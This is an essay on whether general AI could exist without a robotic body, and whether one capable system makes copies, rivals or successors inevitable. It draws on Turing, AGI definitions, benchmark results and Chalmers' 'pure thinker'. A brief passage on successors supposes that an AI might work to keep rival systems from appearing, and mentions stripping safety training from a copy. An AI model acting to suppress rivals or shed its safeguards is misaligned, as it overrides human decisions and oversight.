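# Could an artificial mind exist before it has a body, and would one such mind make others inevitable?

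## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can learn and solve problems across many domains at about human level or above. Philosophers and engineers have long disagreed about whether such a system would need a body. Today's best-known AI systems are language models, which have no body. They are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Their progress raises two questions. Can general intelligence exist in software without a robotic body? And if one capable system appears, are similar or more dangerous ones bound to follow? The questions are related because anyone who has a piece of software can copy it for a small fraction of what it cost to create, which is not true of a robot.

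Both questions concern what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argued that a definition of AGI should focus on capabilities and not require consciousness, partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine.

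### What "without a body" can mean

Embodiment means having a physical body with which to sense and act in the world. Someone who says that an AI system lacks a body may mean that it has no robot with which to move things, that it has no senses, or that it never acts on an environment and then observes the result. These three meanings are in dispute. Nobody disputes that AI systems have physical hardware, since every program runs on chips, but the computer does not count as a body in this debate.

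A system can interact without having senses, or have senses without interacting. A chess program interacts with an opponent but sees and hears nothing, while software that labels photographs has something like sight but no interaction.

Many current models have everything on the list except a robot. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, no points for vision or hearing. It gave GPT-5, from 2025, four out of ten for vision and six out of ten for hearing, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. Models can also act as agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions and observing the results. To fix a bug, for example, an agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system gets no instructions and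 must work out the goal by trying things. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In these tests the model interacts with a virtual environment, and some researchers define embodiment broadly enough to include that.

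Text is an awkward case because people take it in through the eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly, as a string of numbered fragments. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) treat this as a distinct kind of perception that loses some information, as shown by the trouble models have with spelling. They add that a system may not need every kind of input to behave intelligently, though each extra kind probably helps.

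For the first question, a disembodied system is one that runs as software and controls no robotic body, though it may receive text or images and use computer tools. If such a system takes video as input, an argument that thought requires touch or movement still applies to it, but an argument that thought requires only some kind of perception does not.

### Three claims about embodiment

People who think bodies matter for intelligence make claims of different strengths. One is that embodiment is logically necessary, so nothing without a body could count as intelligent, whatever its history. A weaker claim is that a system needs a body to acquire intelligence but might keep that intelligence after losing the body. A still weaker claim is that robots are the quickest practical route to artificial intelligence.

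The literature often fails to distinguish between these claims. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, describes embodiment as the foundation of general intelligence because an embodied AI system necessarily has agency, meaning that it acts on its own goals. Even if that is right, it shows only that having a body is sufficient for agency, and a further argument is needed to show that nothing else is sufficient. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) list embodiment among four "essential ingredients" that, together with language, lie behind symphonies and scientific theories. Their wording fits either of the two stronger claims. It also concerns exceptional achievements, which most people with general intelligence never produce.

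Humans are the only example of general intelligence that anyone has been able to study at length, and all humans have bodies, which makes it hard to tell whether a mind needs one. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) calls this a sample of one and proposes a test that keeps a candidate requirement only if its absence would stop any system, human or not, from acquiring skills across some substantial class of domains. Bakshi thinks that grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, passes this test. Whether grounding requires a body is a separate question.

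Morris and colleagues give the claim about acquisition some support, even though they leave robots out of their definition. They allow that a system may need physical experience to build the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks, or that such experience may be just one way to get it. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) makes the practical claim. It presents embodied intelligence as the key to unblocking progress towards AGI, and cites earlier attempts that failed, including the General Problem Solver of the 1950s and Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. Like modern language models, those programs had no bodies, but they were otherwise so different that their failure is weak evidence about the current approach.

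Evidence against one of these claims can leave the others standing. Suppose that engineers train a program inside a robot for ten years, then copy its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) to a server and scrap the robot. If the program reasons as well as before, embodiment is not logically necessary for intelligence. The experiment doesn't show whether the program could have learned to reason that well without the ten years in a robot. Now suppose that a different program, trained only on text and images, matches an educated adult on every cognitive task. That program did not need its own body to acquire intelligence, but the people who wrote the text had bodies, and a defender of embodiment will ask whether the program relied on their bodily experience. Training in robots might still have been cheaper. Slow progress in robotics, by contrast, counts against the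 practical claim but hardly against the two stronger ones, because the software route could be faster for years and then stall before reaching the goal.

### How much intelligence is enough

The first question also depends on how capable a mind must be to count as generally intelligent, and on whether that includes physical skill. The term AGI, which the physicist Mark Gubrud first used in 1997, has never had one agreed meaning.

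OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention physical tasks. Plumbing and surgery are economically valuable, so whether a system must be able to do physical work depends on what "most" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the charter leaves unclear both what that word means and which tasks qualify. If desk work makes up more than half of the value of all work, a system could in principle qualify without moving an object. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

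Their own framework deliberately leaves out physical tasks. It grades systems by performance and generality, and a "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of test results. One standard version of the theory, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has sixteen broad abilities, including touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out touch and motor skill because they want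 to measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators. But sight and hearing are two of their ten domains, so a system that took in only text could score at most 80%, and less after losing the marks for remembering pictures and voices. By this definition, an AGI needs sight and hearing but not a robotic body. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, and its worst result was zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories.

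Other definitions do require physical work. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee. The most exact version is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A single unified system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask it. It must also average at least 90% on a broad set of expert questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Finally, it has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.

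By Barnett's criteria, software that cannot build the car is not a general AI system, however good it is at everything else. Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, their expert tier of evidence includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and frontier models, the most capable at a given time, already meet it. On that standard, the answer to the first question is yes, and has been for a while. Barnett and the four academics could agree on what the software can do and still reach different verdicts. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that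 AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", neither gave a definition, as AGI Society pointed out, so their statements don't settle much.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects to leaving out physical tasks. It argues that doing so ranks the mental above the physical, which is a value judgment, and that physical tasks are no harder to specify than others. Both points seem right. Morris and colleagues reply in effect that most definitions concern cognitive tasks and that robotics lags behind, but the lag explains why the choice matters without justifying it. Google DeepMind's own position has also become less clear-cut. Burnell and colleagues list motor control alongside computer control among a system's possible outputs, and leave open how evaluators should combine such abilities into a score.

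Software that has never had a body could still meet a definition that requires physical skill. Barnett's car test applies to a system "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so a program that had spent its whole existence on a server would pass if it then worked a borrowed pair of robot arms correctly. A definition that leaves out physical work can also be hard to meet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that counted only non-physical work, but required a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected Barnett's car-building system in 2033. The gap only suggests that the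 non-physical definition is harder to meet, because the forecasts came from different groups.

Researchers have begun to use a separate name, "physical AGI", for the physical goal. *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies without a redesign for each task. Setting that goal aside, the first question is whether software with no robot can reach human level at everything else. A definition can't answer this, because some purely cognitive skill might require bodily experience.

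### Copies, replications and successors

The label AGI matters less for the second question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an AI system may fail to count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car, yet still be a national security concern. The paper singles out sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, none of which is specific to robots.

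The "others" that might follow a first system could be copies, replications or successors. A copy is another running instance of the same weights. A replication is a separate system with the same capability, built by a different developer. A successor is a later system more capable than the first, whoever builds it. A system can also become much more dangerous without becoming more capable, as may happen if someone removes the safety training from a copy.

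If one system exists, others of its kind are possible, but whether they will exist depends on further conditions, which differ for copies and replication. To make a copy, somebody must hold the weights, have spare computing power and want a second instance. A company that sells access to a model easily meets these conditions every day, but a developer could also lock the weights away or delete them. Replication requires more, because other developers must be able to find a method, pay for it and want to use it, and nobody must stop them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised a paper from the research organisation RAND in which this last condition is an open question: if states can suppress rival AI programmes, deterrence becomes possible, and if they cannot, some may press ahead while others hold back.

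Successors can appear only if the first system can be improved on and someone, possibly the system itself, does the improving. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI far beyond human ability would likely emerge from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does the work of AI research. Whether successors appear would then also depend on how the system behaves, since one able to build its successor might decline to, or might work to keep rivals from appearing.

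To call rivals likely is to predict what people will do, given their present aims, whereas to call them inevitable is to say that nothing anyone could still do would prevent them. The bakery on the corner will very likely open tomorrow, but that isn't inevitable, because the baker could choose not to open it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* refers to a clause in the company's charter about assisting other organisations, instead of racing them, late in the development of AGI. Such a clause makes sense only if racing is a choice. It binds only one company, and companies revise their principles. OpenAI did so in 2026, when AGI lost some of its prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The clause is therefore poor evidence that rivals are unlikely, but it does count against calling them inevitable.

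Claims of inevitability also need a time frame. Someone might claim that rivals will appear within a year, or only that they will appear some day whatever anyone does. A treaty that prevented rivals for ten years and then collapsed would refute only the first claim.

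## Turing's proposed brain without a body and the AI systems of 2026

In 1948, when very few electronic computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered whether an artificial mind would need a body. Turing, whose work in the 1930s had laid the foundations of computer science, discussed the question in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory. The report remained unpublished until the late 1960s, more than a decade after his death.

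### The 1948 proposal

Turing wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace each part with machinery. The result would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. It would need to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which he thought would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. Even then, it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but altogether too slow and impracticable.

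Turing proposed to see what could be done with a "brain" that had more or less no body, and at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He suggested five fields for it: games such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker; learning languages; translation; cryptography; and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him most because they need little contact with the outside world. Translation and mathematics need a bit more, and he advised keeping to branches of mathematics that make little use of diagrams. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, since it is the most human, but that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible.

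Turing suspected that a machine would need a body to acquire language, but he did not think a body was logically necessary for intelligence. Elsewhere he expected robots to be the slow route to artificial intelligence, contrary to the practical claim that they are the quickest.

Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing had the players type so that looks, voice and strength could not affect the result. He also suggested that programmers write something like a child's mind and then educate it, which would be less work than writing an adult's. Such a machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. Turing was not much concerned about this, because Helen Keller, the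 American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

Keller's case is better evidence that a pupil can learn without eyes than that one can learn without legs. Her teacher spelled words into her hand, and she learned what they meant by touching and handling things, so her case leaves open whether a pupil with no body could learn.

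At the end of the paper, Turing named two ways to begin. Many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both. Language models later learned English without either approach.

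### Games

Programs without bodies now beat the best people at most of the games on Turing's list. Alexander Douglas wrote a program at Cambridge in 1952 that mastered the first of these, noughts and crosses. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, with a human operator moving the pieces. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge from its programmers. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

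Poker is harder in one respect, because players cannot see each other's cards and have to bluff. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight bridge champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. That result is narrower because the organisers left out the bidding, in which partners use a kind of code to tell each other about their hands.

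Each of these programs was built for one game or a small family of games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, tests something broader, because the player has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. The environments are abstract and turn-based, so, like Turing's games, they require little knowledge of the outside world.

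### Learning a language from text

Turing was wrong about language, and the way in which developers train language models explains why.

Developers start by collecting a very large body of text and cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The model is a network with billions of weights, which start out random. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list, layer by layer, based on the tokens before it. After enough training, the list for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". The network uses the last list to estimate the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next.

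The training program then compares the guess with the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. A probability of 50% costs 0.69 and a probability of 1% costs 4.6. Over a text of *N* tokens, training tries to reduce the average penalty:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position *t*, and the bar means "given everything before it". The program uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more text until the model has processed trillions of tokens.

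The model learns grammar and facts because both help it predict the next word. Nobody gives it a grammar or a dictionary. After "She left the ice cubes in the sun, and an hour later the tray held only", a model that has learned English syntax will predict a noun or an adjective. To put a high probability on "water", it must also have learned something about ice, if only from the way people write about it.

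A model at this stage continues text, and may respond to a question with a list of more questions, so developers train it further. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in 2022. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a second network to predict those rankings, then adjusted the model to produce answers that this network scored highly. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

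More recently, developers have added training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, gets a reward if the final answer is right, and becomes more likely to reason in that way again. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training had raised one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human examples of reasoning.

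Turing saw that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching. If a teacher has no other way of communicating, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The same limit applies when language models are trained with rewards. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and it may come only after thousands of tokens of reasoning. Each token of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), though most tokens are fairly predictable and carry far less. This is one reason developers train models on text first and use rewards later.

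The training works well enough to pass Turing's own test. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-player version of the game in 2025, with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the person 73% of the time, so they were right in 27% of games. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled them 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 learned English without a body, and five minutes of chat is a reasonable test of whether a machine can use the language, though a weak test of intelligence.

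Turing seems to have pictured a machine that would learn words as a toddler does, from a teacher who points at things. He did not consider how much a machine could learn from the patterns of words alone, given enough text, and no machine in 1948 could have stored enough. He estimated the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200,000 *Britannicas* at four characters per token.

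That quantity of text is also the best defence of Turing's doubt. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on roughly a hundred thousand times as many. Senses and movement may be a large part of what lets children learn from so little. If so, Turing was right about how children learn and wrong only to assume that a machine had to learn the same way. People with bodies also wrote the text, and some philosophers think this changes what the models' success shows.

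### Translation

Earlier translation systems learned from pairs of matching texts and could only translate, but general-purpose language models now lead the field. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, Tom Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems across 30 language pairs, using deliberately difficult source texts. Professional annotators marked the errors for about half of the pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was among the best systems in most of those.

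Results for widely spoken languages are weak evidence about Turing's doubt, because the training data contain so much text in them. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea, is a more informative case because almost nothing in it is online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a test from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. Tanzer studied the same material and took the test to provide a human score. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all of this material in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer did.

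The model had never heard Kalamang or interacted with anyone who spoke it, and the human it was compared with had not learned it from speakers either. Both already knew English, so the test shows that a system can learn another language from a book, which is a lesser achievement than learning a first one.

### Cryptography

Turing had spent the war breaking German ciphers, and in 1948 he suggested that cryptography might be the most rewarding of the five fields. He compared it to physics. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key to a constant the physicist has to determine. But cryptography is much easier than physics to handle on a digital machine.

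On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics. Governments already wanted organisations to adopt those standards as a defence against future quantum computers. The companies told the US government first and said the public faces no immediate threat.

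The companies have not said which algorithms are weak or how they found out, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the work the models did by themselves. Both companies appear to take the findings seriously, since they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Breaking a cipher in Turing's sense means recovering a message or a key, and the companies did not say that anyone had done this. The work they described is closer to mathematical research, the last field on Turing's list.

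### Mathematics

Mathematics supplies the most evidence, and the change has been fast. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians because models were getting too good at existing tests. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in Tier 4, its hardest level. Each typically spent weeks on a piece of research and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, traces the benchmark's history. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier system had solved.

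The two scores come from slightly different tests. OpenAI found more errors in the problems than anyone had expected, and after an audit Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 and removed 7. These changes could account for only a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. A model can also reach a correct answer without a proper argument. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, described earlier systems looking for numerical shortcuts, but found Astra's solution close to his own.

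Models can also now prove things that nobody had proved before, most famously the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough *s*, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from a well-understood set at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. Turing used the Manchester computer in 1950 to look for a counterexample.

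On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Volunteers certified the result the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that its theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement with the same name, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

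Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him, for example by taking a step so bold that he expected it to astonish mathematicians. The collaboration took months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

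The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was proved earlier the same month, with less apparent human guidance. It concerns polynomials of degree *d* that take *n* yes-or-no inputs, always give a value between 0 and 1, and vary by a reasonable amount. In any such polynomial, at least one input has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), however large *n* is. Influence measures how much the value tends to change when that input flips. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model, and PSI has published a complete version in Lean. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speed-up, on yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that most experts, himself included, already doubted that such speed-ups existed,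 and that the result does not change how anyone builds quantum computers.

Later that month, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more astonished by a result on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and for decades many experts expected the best possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson was most surprised that an AI could show that no method does better, since he had thought this might be nearly as hard as the most famous open problem in his field.

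Famous successes are a poor guide to how often models succeed, though. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They picked 68 of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős, gave five AI systems $300 per problem and allowed no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other systems solved none. That rate is low, but every problem had defeated the mathematicians who tried it, and $300 is far less than months of work with an expert would cost.

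AI systems do much better on research problems that someone has already solved. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, set ten problems in October 2026 with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36. An academic team's software, which runs many Astra queries and combines them, solved nine, for $1,888.

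### From five fields to general intelligence

Turing chose most of the five fields because a machine could work in them with little knowledge of the outside world, so success in all five does not establish general intelligence. If software without a body has a weakness, it is less likely to show up in these fields than almost anywhere else.

In 1997 the inference would have been hopeless, since Deep Blue could only play chess. It is much stronger now because a single model, GPT-6 Astra, can work out unfamiliar games, solve research problems in mathematics, write software and fill in tax forms. Definitions of AGI require this breadth, at least those that leave out physical tasks.

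Apart from language, the five fields also have results that a program can check. It can tell who won a chess game, whether a decryption makes sense and whether a proof is valid, so developers can use rewards to train AI on enormous numbers of such tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of dangers from AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. That includes plenty of desk work, such as writing software that must pass tests or balancing accounts. But a manager deciding which of two projects to drop may not find out for years whether the choice was right, and a teacher may never learn which explanation helped.

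Even within mathematics, AI systems do worse at the parts that are harder to check. The reviewers for First Proof found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions. The academic team's software, which got nine problems right, received negative average scores for a third of its answers, and the organisers called the writing generally weak. Mathematicians also have to explain their proofs to colleagues, and much office work consists mainly of explaining.

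AI models score high but not perfectly on tests of ordinary computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks by operating the programs on a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Models' strength also varies between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indices that combine many tests. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

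OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in 2025, comes closer to the company's own definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. The test covers 44 occupations, and professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in 70.9% of comparisons. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for Astra, so it is unclear whether Astra meets the definition. Even a high score would not settle the matter, because GDPval gives the model a self-contained assignment with the relevant files attached, and in many jobs the difficult part is working out what the assignment should be.

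The best-known measure of how well AI handles long software tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 that length was about an hour for the best model. In February 2026 METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 14.5 hours. The range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Stronger models have appeared since. A 50% success rate is also a lenient standard, since few employers would accept it from their staff.

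A 14-hour task is still short compared with a job. An accountant in her third year with a client remembers which figures were wrong in the first year, and tests made up of separate tasks do not measure whether a model could learn this way. GPT-5, the 2025 model that scored zero for storing new long-term memories, clearly could not learn this way. Later models still depend on other software to retain what they have worked out. ARC Prize found that Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

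## Arguments over whether thought needs senses

Some philosophers and linguists argue that software without a body doesn't think, even when it proves famous theorems. They hold that words mean nothing to a program that has never seen or touched the things the words stand for, however good its answers look. A few have also predicted that such a program will eventually give bad answers. Test results can refute that prediction but not the claim about meaning, which people have debated mostly with thought experiments.

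### The floating man and the pure thinker

In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown, floating in empty space. His eyes are covered, he feels no current of air, and his limbs do not touch one another. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence, but not that of his limbs or of anything outside him. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta, a later medieval thinker, used the case to argue that self-consciousness does not require knowledge from the senses.

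The floating man does have senses, though. He would see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he can probably feel the position of his arms. He is also created fully formed, so the story leaves out how he learned to think.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) describes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or even form mental images. No known human fits the description. Even Helen Keller could touch, taste and smell, and Chalmers thinks a baby with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. He asks whether any being could be a pure thinker, and suggests an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

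A pure thinker, meaning a system that thinks without senses, seems conceivable at first sight, and Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in several theories of the mind. It is plausible that some concepts, such as red, consist partly of sensory experience, that some thoughts, such as those about water, depend on a connection to water itself, and that some thinking involves the body. But to rule out a pure thinker, one of these claims would have to hold for all thought, including the thought that two plus two is four, and the evidence for that is poor. Scientists might still discover that human thinking has a hidden essence that involves the senses. An AI system without senses would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking", but he thinks schminking would be about as good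 as thinking.

Being able to conceive of something is weak evidence that it is possible. For centuries mathematicians could conceive of a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, a claim about whole numbers, but Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s showed that none is possible. Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, but they do put the burden on his opponents to explain why a mind would need eyes or hands to do arithmetic. Even Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, made an exception for angels. But even if a mind could think without senses, it might be impossible for anyone to build or teach one.

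### The argument from sensory grounding

Chalmers uses the pure thinker to answer an argument against language models, which he sets out like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a sense. Human senses take in information from outside, produce experiences, and represent things in a picture-like way. If taking in information is enough, a language model has a sense for text, and models that process photographs and sound have more senses. If a sense requires experience, it is unclear whether even a model connected to a camera has one. Chalmers thinks the second premise is more clearly false, because a pure thinker would be a counterexample.

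Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker's thoughts would have limits. It could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and form hypotheses about the structure of the outside world. It could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, or know how to ride a bicycle. It might know the geometry of space without having the idea of space that people get from seeing it. It could not pick out an object as "that one", or think about Barack Obama except by a description that happened to fit him. Chalmers compares its grasp of colour to that of Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

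Many of these limits disappear if the thinker can read and write. After enough sentences about Obama, it can think about him much as a newspaper reader who has never met him does. It still can't fully grasp *red*, but this may have little effect on its performance. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input on exams such as those for law school, and the scores were usually equal or close. This shows that a system can do well without its own eyes. But the text-only version had learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who can see, so the comparison doesn't show that a system could do well if nobody could see.

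In the slides for a 2023 debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers answered "no" to the title question, but "yes" for some kinds of understanding. On whether the models of the time understood, he answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He has not claimed that those models could think.

### The dictionary and the octopus

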